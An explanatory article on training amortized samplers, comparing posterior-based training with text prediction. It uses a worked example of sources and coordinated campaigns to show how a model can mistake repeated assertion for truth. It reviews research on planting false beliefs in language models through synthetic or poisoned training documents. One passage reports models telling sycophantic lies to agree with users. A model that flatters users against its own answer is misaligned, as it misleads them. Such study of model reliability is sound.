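# Training amortized samplers on a generative model's posterior or on observed text

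## What an amortized sampler does

An amortized sampler is a neural network that takes an observation and proposes hidden facts that could explain it. A medical sampler might take a set of test results and propose diseases. A sampler that reads the news might take three articles about an event and propose an explanation that includes whether the event happened and why three outlets reported it. The network may propose different explanations when it is run twice on the same input. A well-trained network proposes each explanation about as often as it is likely to be correct, given the input.

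Engineers train such networks in two broad ways. One is to write down a probability model of the world and train the network to match what that model implies about the hidden facts. The other is to skip the model and fit the network directly to what people wrote. Either method can produce a network that treats a claim as true because people say it.

### The generative model and its posterior

A generative model is a probability model of hidden facts and the observations they produce. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) presents such models as recipes. Its simplest recipe for a sentence is to draw a hidden category, then draw each word with probabilities that depend on that category. A reader sees only the words, so the category is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody observes. A generative model that aims to cover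 the world at large is called a world model.

A much smaller example has two latent variables. Someone has circulated a claim, and each of three sources may or may not repeat it.

1. The claim is true (t = 1) with probability 0.4 and false (t = 0) with probability 0.6.
2. A coordinated campaign to spread the claim (b = 1) exists with probability 0.03 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false.
3. Under a campaign, every source asserts the claim. Without one, each source asserts it independently, with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false.

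The truth variable t represents whether the claim is true, while an assertion is the observed event that a source made the claim. Suppose all three sources assert it. What should we believe about t and b?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write z for the latent variables and x for the observation:

p(z | x) = p(z) × p(x | z) / p(x)

The prior p(z) is the probability of an explanation before anyone looks at the sources. The likelihood p(x | z) is the probability of the observation if that explanation holds. Their product is the explanation's joint weight. The denominator p(x) is the sum of the joint weights over all explanations, so dividing each weight by it makes them add up to one. The normalized weights are the posterior p(z | x), the generative model's probabilities for the latent variables given the observation.

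| Explanation (t, b) | Prior | Probability of three assertions | Joint weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, no campaign (1,0) | 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.388 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.2829 | 0.582 |
| True, with a campaign (1,1) | 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 | 1 | 0.0120 | 0.025 |
| False, with a campaign (0,1) | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.180 | 1 | 0.1800 | 0.370 |
| False, no campaign (0,0) | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.420 | 0.3³ = 0.027 | 0.0113 | 0.023 |
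| Total | 1 | | 0.4862 | 1 |

The probabilities of the two rows in which the claim is true add up to 0.582 + 0.025 = 0.607 (0.6065 before rounding). The most probable explanation is that the claim is true and there was no campaign, but "false, with a campaign" still has probability 0.370. A minority hypothesis is an explanation like this one, which has substantial posterior probability but isn't the most probable. A sampler can fail to produce it while still getting the most probable explanation right.

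### Assertion and truth

All three sources assert the claim, yet its probability has risen only from 0.4 to 0.607. Someone who reasons "everybody says so" would put it close to 1. This is the assertion-truth shortcut, the error of treating a claim as true just because someone asserted it.

Agreement among more sources doesn't necessarily make a claim more likely to be true. With ten unanimous sources instead of three, the same calculation gives a lower probability, 0.450. Ten independent sources would all assert a true claim only about 35% of the time, whereas sources in a campaign always agree, so past a certain point agreement is evidence of coordination.

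*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the separation of assertion from truth a founding requirement of the AI system it proposes. The work comes largely from LawZero, a research organization in Montreal. The system treats most ordinary text as "communication acts", records that a named source made a claim at a given time and place. One example is a 2025 statement by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record establishes only that the Society made the statement. The truth of the claim is a latent variable with its own probability, presumably tiny because the claim fits so badly with the rest of the data. Wherever the data contain "Author A wrote X", the latent variables that might explain it must include "X is true". The paper gives requirements for converting raw text into such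 records but no finished algorithm, so this is so far a design principle, without proof that the conversion works at scale.

The small example follows the same principle. It keeps t separate from the assertions and includes a rival explanation for why the sources agree. Whoever wrote the recipe built in both features, which do not follow from Bayes' rule.

### Why exact inference gives out

The table above needed four rows. Kim and colleagues call this method enumeration, and it works well when the latent variables can take only a few values. The denominator is the hard part to compute because it sums the joint weights of every explanation. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows, so thirty variables require over a billion rows and three hundred require more than 10⁹⁰. If a latent variable is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and when neural networks supply the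 probabilities, that integral is generally impossible to calculate exactly, even in fairly simple cases.

Real problems quickly reach these sizes. In *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu (2024) studies which variables cause which others. Each explanation is a diagram of arrows, and there are too many possible diagrams to compute the exact posterior. The problem is worse for the world model of Bengio and colleagues, which assigns a true-or-false variable to every valid statement in natural language, mathematics and code. No computer can sum over all of these, so they train a network, the Explainer, to propose a small set of relevant latent statements for each question.

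The sum is infeasible to compute, but the joint weight of any one explanation is usually still easy. For "false, with a campaign", it was 0.6 × 0.3 × 1. Several training methods rely on this difference.

Statisticians had ways to avoid computing the sum long before neural networks. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves from one explanation to another, following rules that ensure that in the long run it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference adjusts a simple distribution until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* that both methods have to be run again in full whenever new observations come in, as when a health agency publishes new case counts or corrects old ones.

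### What amortization buys

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) defines an amortized algorithm as one that, once run, allows inference for any observation without heavy computation. The heavy computation happens while training a single network, also called an inference network, which is then used for every observation. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) relates the term to accounting, where it means gradually writing off an initial cost. Its example is the language model BLOOM. Training BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours, roughly what 72 Australian households use in a year, while producing a text with the trained model takes far less energy than boiling water for a cup of tea.

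Their more telling example is a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day. The conventional method estimates carbon dioxide from each measurement by solving a separate Bayesian problem through a physics model. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues report that speedups of at least a hundredfold are typical for networks that return a single best estimate, which is easier than sampling. Networks have since produced full posteriors too. In three case studies in *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026), they closely matched Stan, a standard program for MCMC, on models with more than 6,500 parameters, in one near-instant pass.

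Amortization introduces a new source of error. A network that is too inflexible, or trained on too few cases, misses the posterior by some margin, which statisticians call the amortization gap. The network may also be unreliable on cases unlike those in its training data. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which trains its network on simulated datasets, treats the network's answers as valid only within the range of cases that the simulator can produce. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) warns that accuracy and stability degrade once the process behind the data departs from the training conditions. For example, a sampler trained only on cases with three sources may do badly with ten, even though Bayes' rule applies equally to both.

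### Four choices that people run together

Training requires a measure of how far the sampler's distribution q is from the posterior p. The usual measures are the two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p).

Forward KL, KL(p||q), is the average of log(p/q) over explanations drawn from the posterior p. It penalizes the sampler q for missing explanations that are possible under p. Reverse KL, KL(q||p), is the average of log(q/p) over explanations drawn from the sampler. It penalizes the sampler for proposing explanations that are improbable under p.

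Both KL divergences are zero exactly when q equals p. When the network cannot match the posterior exactly, they lead to different samplers. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues note that a sampler fitted by reverse KL tends to concentrate on one peak of the posterior, while one fitted by forward KL spreads over all of them.

Training an amortized sampler involves four separate decisions: which observations the network sees (real ones or ones simulated from the generative model), what its output must match (the model's posterior or text people wrote), which divergence to use, and who or what proposes the latent values for the training step. The common description "trained on the model" does not distinguish these decisions. The main methods combine them as follows.

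| Method | Observations | What the sampler must match | Divergence minimized | Who proposes the latent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting to text | Real text | What people wrote | Forward KL, with the distribution of the text in the place of p | The people who wrote the text |
| Sleep phase | Simulated from the model | The model's posterior | Forward KL | The generative model |
| Reverse KL | Real or simulated | The model's posterior | Reverse KL | The sampler |
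| Trajectory balance | Real or simulated | The model's posterior | A squared difference of logarithms | The sampler or any other source |

The sleep phase is named after the wake-sleep algorithm of Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), described in *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks*. In the example, a computer repeats the three-step recipe many times, drawing t, then b, then the assertions, and trains the network to recover (t, b) from the assertions alone. About 49% of simulated cases show three assertions (the 0.4862 at the foot of the table), and about 37% of those are false claims with a campaign behind them. The network can learn the posterior from these frequencies without anyone calculating it. Mittal and colleagues show that forward KL reduces to this easy form only when the observations come from the generative model itself. Training on real observations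 would first require draws from the true posterior, which are not available.

Reverse KL instead trains the network on explanations it proposes itself. The three assertions it is given can come from any source. If it proposes "false, with a campaign", a program computes the joint weight of that explanation, 0.1800, and compares it with the probability the network gave it. The total weight of 0.4862 doesn't need to be known, because it is the same for every explanation and shifts the loss by a constant. *ADAVI* (2021) describes forward KL as taking advantage of being able to sample from the generative model, and reverse KL as taking advantage of being able to evaluate its joint density.

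Trajectory balance also uses joint weights. It is a loss for generative flow networks (GFlowNets), samplers that build an explanation piece by piece, and it is zero when the sampler draws each outcome in proportion to its joint weight. Training is on-policy if the proposals come from the sampler itself and off-policy if they come from another source. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proved that on-policy trajectory balance and reverse KL update the sampler in the same direction on average. Off-policy, the two updates differ, and an engineer can train the sampler on explanations it would seldom propose itself.

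Of the methods that target a posterior, only the sleep phase has to train on the model's samples. Reverse KL and trajectory balance use the model's probabilities. The reverse-KL procedure in Zammit-Mangion and colleagues also simulates its observations, but it draws latent values from the sampler and corrects them using the probability the model assigns.

Mittal and colleagues value reverse KL partly because it can train on a steady stream of real data even when the model is wrong, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a curved process. Real data train the sampler on the kind of input it will be used on, but they don't change the target, which is still the model's posterior. If campaigns actually accompany false claims twice as often as the 0.3 in the recipe, a sampler trained on real articles by reverse KL will still learn to answer three assertions with "false, with a campaign" 37%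 of the time.

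## Training a network directly on observed text

An engineer without a generative model can still train a network to continue observed text, which is plentiful. Language model training starts this way. A program feeds the network a passage, reads its probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over a large collection of text is called maximum likelihood training, because it searches for the network under which the collected text is most probable.

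### What a perfect text predictor answers

Write r(y | x) for how often continuation y follows passage x in the text, and q(y | x) for the probability the network gives it. The average loss after passage x is

−Σ r(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(r) + KL(r‖q)

The sum runs over possible continuations. H(r) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows r exactly, and training cannot change it. A perfect network reproduces the frequencies of the text, which makes the KL term zero, so its output forecasts what someone will write next.

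Suppose that three sources have asserted the claim in the running example and a fourth, which follows the same rules, is about to publish. The correct forecast averages over the four explanations, using the rounded posterior from the table:

0.582 × 0.9 + 0.025 × 1 + 0.370 × 1 + 0.023 × 0.3 = 0.926

The fourth source will assert the claim with probability 0.926, while the claim is true with probability 0.607. Both numbers are correct, but treating the first as the network's estimate of the second is the assertion-truth shortcut. Training pushes the network away from 0.607, because forecasting 0.607 for the fourth source gives an average loss of 0.53 (in natural logarithms), while forecasting 0.926 gives 0.27.

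Training on more text of the same kind only brings the network's output closer to 0.926. Adding sources can widen the gap between how likely the next source is to assert the claim and how likely the claim is to be true. After ten sources have all asserted it, the probability that an eleventh will too is 0.959, while the probability that the claim is true has fallen to 0.450.

A more basic problem is that a network trained only on assertions cannot learn whether sources prefer to assert true claims or false ones. If "true" and "false" are swapped throughout the recipe, most claims are true and independent sources prefer to assert the false ones. The swapped recipe produces the same assertions at the same frequencies, so it trains the same network, but after three assertions the claim is now true with probability of only about 0.39. Distinguishing the two recipes requires outside knowledge,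 such as a check on which claims turned out to be true.

### Labels, explanations and hidden thoughts

Next-token prediction has no truth variable in its target. Other ways of fitting a network to what people wrote seem to come closer.

One method is supervised training on truth labels, in which people mark claims as true or false and the network learns to predict the mark. If the marks are always right and the labeled cases follow the recipe, the best answer to three assertions is 0.607, the correct value. But the target is the labelers' verdict, so if they check claims carefully but are fooled by every campaign, they will mark the claim true in three of the table's four rows, and the best answer becomes 0.977.

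Labels also have to cover the right cases. The nearest evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on truth labels to predict "true" or "false" from a language model's internal activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance level. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but nearly failed, at about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model had dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Adding such lies to the training set restored good performance. This matters here because the network must also handle cases where someone's assertion conflicts with the model's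 own answer, and the original labels did little to prepare the probes for them.

Another method is to train the network to imitate explanations that people wrote, using observations paired with someone's account of each. The trained network can look just like an amortized sampler. Given three articles, for example, it might output "the claim is true and the outlets checked it independently". But it learns to match how often people offer each explanation. If one writer in twenty suspects a campaign, a perfect imitator outputs that explanation 5% of the time, although the posterior probability of a campaign is 0.395. The network's output may well include a statement about whether the claim is true, but it imitates that statement as just another assertion by the account's writer.

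The most ambitious variant fits text through inferred hidden thoughts. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a stretch of text X as the product of a thought Z, the background knowledge and reasoning that the writer left out. One language model learns both the joint distribution p(Z, X) and a sampler q(Z | X):

1. A program cuts each document into chunks, and GPT-4o-mini, an existing language model, writes a plausible thought for each chunk. These stand in for human thoughts, which nobody recorded.
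2. A coin flip decides whether the thought goes before its chunk or after it. Placed before, it trains the model to generate a thought and then the text. Placed after, it trains the model to infer the thought from the text.
3. The model then takes over from GPT-4o-mini. It draws four candidate thoughts for each chunk and gives each the weight p(Z, X) / q(Z | X). This favors thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the text probable, and corrects for those the sampler proposes too readily.
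4. The program keeps one candidate, chosen at random in proportion to the weights, trains on the result and repeats the cycle.

A model of 1.1 billion parameters scored 5.7% on the MATH benchmark after training repeatedly on 480 million tokens of raw mathematical web text, and 25.4% when GPT-4o-mini's thoughts were added to that text. Training on 8 billion tokens of fresh raw text gave only 11.2%. When the model wrote the thoughts itself, its performance kept improving for at least three cycles.

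This method resembles posterior inference much more closely than the others because it has a latent variable, a prior and a likelihood. But the latent variable is what the writer was thinking, and there is no separate variable for whether the writer was right. The thought that best explains a Flat Earth Society statement is a flat-earther's thought. A candidate thought may include the judgment that the claim is false, but it gains weight only if it makes the text more probable. The difference between explaining the text and being right may matter little in mathematics, where correct solutions usually come from correct reasoning, but it matters more for disputed claims. Other methods train samplers for a fixed language model's posterior, and they belong with training on a model's probabilities.

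### Why text training might still find the truth

The best argument for text training is that truth affects what people write, so tracking it helps a network predict text. In the running example, without a campaign, the fourth source is three times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one. A network that forecasts well across many records must do something equivalent to weighing those possibilities. Its internal activations might therefore carry a usable signal about truth, even if its output is a forecast of assertions.

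*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a signal can arise. It proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only indirect support, because the labels describe whether an event happened. A merger that fell through would be labeled false, but a sentence reporting that it fell through can be true.

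Their experiment is more convincing. They trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences that each paired two subjects with attributes, such as a country with its capital. Both attributes in a sequence were either correct or random. A network that can infer which from the first pair can better predict the second attribute. This can reduce its prediction loss by at most one bit, when half the sequences are correct. The network memorized the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500, its activations abruptly began to separate true sequences from false ones, and it assigned a lower probability to the memorized answer when the first pair was false.

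Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, behaved similarly. After two false sentences, it assigned the correct answer in the next sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower than after true ones. Pushing its activations toward the "true" side tended to restore the correct answer.

Ravfogel and colleagues credit a related account, based on truthful personas, to Joshi and colleagues (2024) among others. In this account, a language model learns to imitate types of writer, some more reliable than others, and may recognize the reliable ones by style, such as the formal prose of an encyclopedia. The tiny transformer had no stylistic cues, so a truth signal can develop without them. Where a model does rely on style, it would treat a campaign that writes like an encyclopedia as equally credible. Marking each claim with its source gives a model more information for judging reliability.

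This argument applies only where a claim's truth changes what people write. In the example, every source asserts the claim during a campaign, whether it is true or false. "True, with a campaign" and "false, with a campaign" therefore predict identical text, so the network can't lower its loss by distinguishing them.

### What the internal signals track

Truth probes detect something beyond wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that uses only the words of each statement. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes scored 0.97 and the word classifier scored 0.49, about chance. The probes' advantage was weaker in other tests. Probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones scored 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

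The signal also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In some early layers, these probes were almost always right on similar statements and almost always wrong on negated ones, so they had learned something closer to sentence polarity than truth. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but probes became less reliable when judging a statement required several steps of counting or arithmetic.

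The signal also doesn't strengthen steadily as a model reads more text. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo3 models at successive points in training. Each prompt gave obviously true and obviously false claims as examples, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. A model that judges claims by how true they sound fails this test. The models switched back and forth between passing and failing, even after trillions of tokens.

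None of this shows whether a probe detects truth or only what is presented as true in the training text. The two agree for most facts, so distinguishing them requires a test in which the training text is false. Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their toy setting as the attribute that appears most often with a subject, so their result cannot distinguish the two either.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if a false fact were true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For most of the facts, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements then classified the false version as true and the real one as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In a smaller model, a probe trained specifically to detect planted facts still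 picked out most of them, though it missed the most plausible. Slocum and colleagues caution that this probe may have detected quirks of the synthetic documents.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found similar evidence with a method that needs no truth labels. They translated a model's intermediate activations into words and counted how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. After a model was trained on documents about one false fact, such words still appeared for other falsehoods but not for that one. The internal signal is real and useful, but enough consistent text can change it.

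### Making a false claim more common

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how a model's answers change with the share of false text in its training data. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-established facts. They paired each fact with a plausible false version, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck, or that the fastest animal is the tiger rather than the cheetah. The texts imitated news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic prose. Only the share of texts containing the false version varied.

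| Share of texts with the false version | Share of answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The models' answers did not match the new frequencies, presumably because earlier training had included the correct facts many times. But false answers became steadily more common as false texts did, and the models did not become visibly less sure, with ambiguous answers mostly staying between 25% and 35%. When asked to justify a false answer, models early in the training produced coherent explanations, for example that helium has four protons. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a network has distinguished what is true from what is often repeated. The experiment used few facts and fairly small models, and its new training text covered only those facts, so the percentages would not carry over directly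 to a large model trained on the web.

Knowledge from earlier training complicates those results. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) removed it by training small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when they all followed one consistent false rule. Models with up to 3 billion parameters also showed no preference for the correct solution over the consistent false one. When consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones, the network usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when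 80% were false.

The correct answer did slightly beat one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Otherwise the pattern matches the two kinds of false claim in the running example. Text training can discount independent mistakes a little because they differ from one another, but it has no evident way to discount the same mistake repeated by a campaign.

The same weakness can appear when the assertions are in the prompt, where a sampler would receive them. In one experiment in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a single wrong answer with no speaker attached swayed the model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), groups of language-model agents discussed climate claims. Groups using one of the models drifted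 toward affirming whatever claim they discussed, so rewording a false claim as its negation reversed the outcome.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 models false statements such as "London is the capital of France" in 19 different phrasings, and found that larger and instruction-tuned models tended to go along with them less often. Those models could use what they had learned from earlier text, but there is no earlier text about a new claim that only three sources have reported.

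## Writing a generative model that separates truth from assertion

Unlike text prediction, a generative model can include a variable for whether a claim is true. Adding this variable does little by itself, because its posterior probability depends on the rest of the model, and above all on how the model accounts for agreement among sources.

### Three parts of the recipe

In the running example, what we can infer about the truth variable t from the assertions depends on the rates at which independent sources assert true and false claims, and on the campaign variable b, a shared cause of agreement.

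An engineer who leaves out t can only forecast assertions. One who keeps t but assumes that sources never assert false claims has written the assertion-truth shortcut into the model, since a single assertion then proves the claim. Leaving out b looks more innocent. The recipe still has a truth variable and fallible sources, and Bayes' rule gives these odds after three assertions:

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.3)³ = 18

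Odds of 18 to 1 correspond to a probability of 18/19, or 0.947, compared with 0.607 under the full recipe. A perfect sampler for the reduced model therefore proposes "true" 94.7% of the time. Training the sampler longer can't help, because 0.947 is the correct posterior for that model. The gap grows with more sources. With ten assertions, the reduced model gives odds of 39,366 to 1, a probability above 0.9999, compared with 0.450 under the full recipe.

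Better information about each source helps only partly. Suppose the engineer compares each source's past assertions with what turned out to be true, and finds that a source asserts 90.3% of true claims and 51% of false ones, averaged over claims with and without campaigns. With those rates, the recipe without campaigns gives a probability of 0.787 that a claim is true after three assertions, and 0.995 after ten. The rates are correct for each source individually, but the recipe still counts one campaign as several independent pieces of evidence.

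### What a track record reveals

Database researchers ran into this problem when they merged data from websites that contradicted one another, and their field is called truth discovery or data fusion. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) models truth as a latent variable. It gives each source one error rate for asserting false things and another for omitting true ones, and the running example has both kinds of error.

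*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) adds copying between sources. In its example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. A simple majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. With the copiers removed, the vote gets four right and ties on the fifth. Giving more weight to the more accurate source breaks the tie correctly.

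The best clue to copying is a shared mistake. If two independent sources have accuracies A₁ and A₂, and there are n equally likely wrong answers, then

- both give the true answer with probability A₁A₂;
- both give the same false answer with probability (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n.

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has five equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they both give the true answer with probability 0.64 and the same false answer with probability 0.008. If one copies everything from the other, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A shared true answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25, while a shared false answer multiplies them by 25. For a yes-or-no claim, which has just one wrong answer, a shared false answer multiplies the odds by only 5.

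*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) pointed out that this reasoning is circular. Finding the copiers requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn requires knowing who copies. The usual solution is to estimate the truth, the sources' accuracies and the copying in turn, repeating until the estimates converge.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes when copying is hard to detect. Copies of an accurate source share few mistakes, so they look like independent agreement. Methods that look for direct copying between pairs of sources can also misread cases where many sources copy one origin or copy through a chain. A campaign resembles many sources copying one origin, but the origin may not appear in the data. If the campaign uses new accounts, there is also no track record to examine, and the model has to rely on its prior probability that campaigns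 exist.

### LawZero's two rules

Bengio and colleagues want to do this for statements in ordinary language, on any subject. Their first step, contextualization, labels every record in the training data as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Everything else, including theories in scientific papers, is a communication act, which records only who said what, where and when.

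Recording that a source made a claim, instead of recording the claim as fact, gives reliable data even when the claim is false. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example that Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it doesn't. Sentences that make no claim, such as "Hello!", can also stay in the data, because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

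The boundary between the two kinds is less clear than the definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are well established, but they are conclusions from many observations, not measurements, program outputs or proofs. Somebody has to decide which conclusions qualify as facts, and a mistake here does more damage than one elsewhere, because the model treats a factual record as true without comparing it with rival explanations.

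The second rule, Requirement 4.6, requires the explanation of every record that asserts a claim to include the claim's truth variable. The network then has to assign the claim a probability each time, even in fields where nobody has verified anything. Training on observed statements alone would not give it this practice.

In the running example, contextualization supplies the three records and Requirement 4.6 supplies t. Neither rule supplies b, so the recipe without campaigns satisfies both and still gives 0.947. Fornasiere and colleagues consider an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat" and argue that a contextualized dataset "has no such issue", because each repetition only teaches the model about the people who make the claim. That holds if the model includes an explanation for the flood other than the claim being true. Otherwise, every additional contextualized record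 raises the claim's probability.

Unlike the reduced recipe, LawZero's full design doesn't rule out campaigns. Its prior gives some probability to every causal model that can be written as a program, and more to shorter ones. The design also requires at least one of these models to be correct. Campaigns, shared prejudices and common textbooks are therefore all possible explanations in principle. Their weight depends on the prior and the data, and using them in practice also depends on the Explainer, the network that proposes explanations.

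Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees are relative to the posterior, not to the world. They call a predictor honest if it matches the posterior without regard to the effects of its answers, so a sampler that gives 0.947 for the reduced recipe is honest in this sense. They note that the posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad, the data are too few or the model is misspecified. Their safety theorem does not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers.

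Two assumptions are meant to connect the posterior with the truth. Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior will typically give factual variables a central role in explaining what people say. Assumption 4.11 is that the trained network will interpret statements as intended, or at least will not confidently exclude the intended reading. Bengio and colleagues call these "empirical adequacy premises", not proven consequences of the framework, and suggest ways to test both.

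### When truth is the cheaper explanation

The case for Assumption 4.10 is largely about compression. People's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a model that includes those causes should predict their statements better. One fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can also explain laboratory readings, patents, safety warnings and textbook entries in several languages. A model that represents only what people said has to account for each of these separately. Facts also constrain one another more than statements do, since people can make statements that contradict each other.

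This argument works well against a model in which nothing connects the assertions. It is weaker against a model that gives each claim one shared variable meaning "people repeat this", because that variable can explain a set of assertions as well as a truth variable can.

In the running example, suppose an engineer doesn't know the numbers in the recipe, leaves out campaigns, and fits the remaining model to an unlimited supply of records from the three sources. If the engineer labels the more often asserted group of claims "true", the best fit has 57% of claims true, with sources asserting 94% of the true ones and 30.5% of the false ones. This model reproduces exactly how often none, one, two or all three of the sources assert a claim. Yet it gives a claim asserted by all three a 0.975 probability of being true. The variable labeled "true" now means something close to "widely repeated".

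The problem is still hard to detect with a fourth source. The fitted model predicts that all four will assert the claim in 44.94% of cases, and the true figure is 45.00%. With ten sources the figures are 30.8% and 32.7%, a difference that a few thousand cases could detect. The engineer might then add a campaign variable and recover the right pattern of assertions. But the engineer can't learn from assertions what share of the claims backed by campaigns are true, since a campaign produces the same text whether or not the claim is true. Depending on that share, the probability of the claim after three assertions could be anything from 0.582 to 0.977, so the engineer would need outside knowledge about campaigns to get 0.607.

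That knowledge has to come from evidence about the truth that doesn't pass through the sources. Suppose someone checks the claim by a method that is right 95% of the time and that campaigns can't influence. With one check per claim, a truth variable isn't worthwhile, because a model without a truth variable can learn that about 60% of unanimously asserted claims pass. It becomes worthwhile with two independent checks, because they usually agree and only the truth of the claim explains why. In the example, the truth variable then saves about half a bit for each unanimously asserted claim. The saving grows with more checks and with more claims that depend on the same fact.

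Truth should therefore be the simpler explanation for claims about the compound and about the shape of the Earth, which also affects flight times, satellite orbits and what sailors see on the horizon. It has much less advantage for a rumor about a private meeting, a historical anecdote that every book copies from one chronicle, or a motive that someone attributes to a politician.

Studies of text prediction give two further reasons for caution. In the toy setting of Ravfogel and colleagues, a network can gain at most one bit by tracking truth when half of the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so rare falsehoods provide little incentive to represent truth. Krestnikov began with a compression argument much like LawZero's, that random errors have to be memorized one at a time while a consistent false rule can be as short as the true one. If networks favored shorter theories,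 lengthening the false rule should have raised the correct answer's share of the probability. But when Krestnikov increased the number of constants in the false rule from 1 to 64, that share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%, in the largest model tested this way.

The predictability of the false answers had a clearer effect. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct answer received about 55–57% of the probability when nothing in the problem indicated which false answer the training text would use, and about 43–45% when a single digit did. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they measured. The result shows that ordinary training can't be relied on to prefer the truth for being simple. It doesn't refute Assumption 4.10, because these networks had no explicit truth variable or prior over causal models.

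A related risk to Assumption 4.11 is that a variable's meaning may not match its name, as happened in the fitted model. Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable named by a sentence has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements as well as the assertions, so a hidden meaning would require a longer description of the data. This is a good reply where such evidence is plentiful. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio (2025) which part of the program might prove hardest, and he named this one. He said he had arguments against such a drift in meaning but couldn't completely rule it out.

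### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that the extra structure is necessary. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested that current language models already represent truth internally and mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed but said that nobody can query that representation directly, because a language model responds as some person would, whereas his design provides a separate form of question about what is true. He added that current models do absorb errors that most people share, such as common prejudices.

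Widely shared errors are hard for a contextualized model too. Flat-Earth claims have an obvious explanation other than being true, which is that a small group holds beliefs that conflict with a great deal of physical evidence. But when nearly every source agrees and few people have checked, "the claim is true" may explain the records just as well as "everyone shares the same mistake". Contextualization allows for the second explanation but doesn't provide evidence for it.

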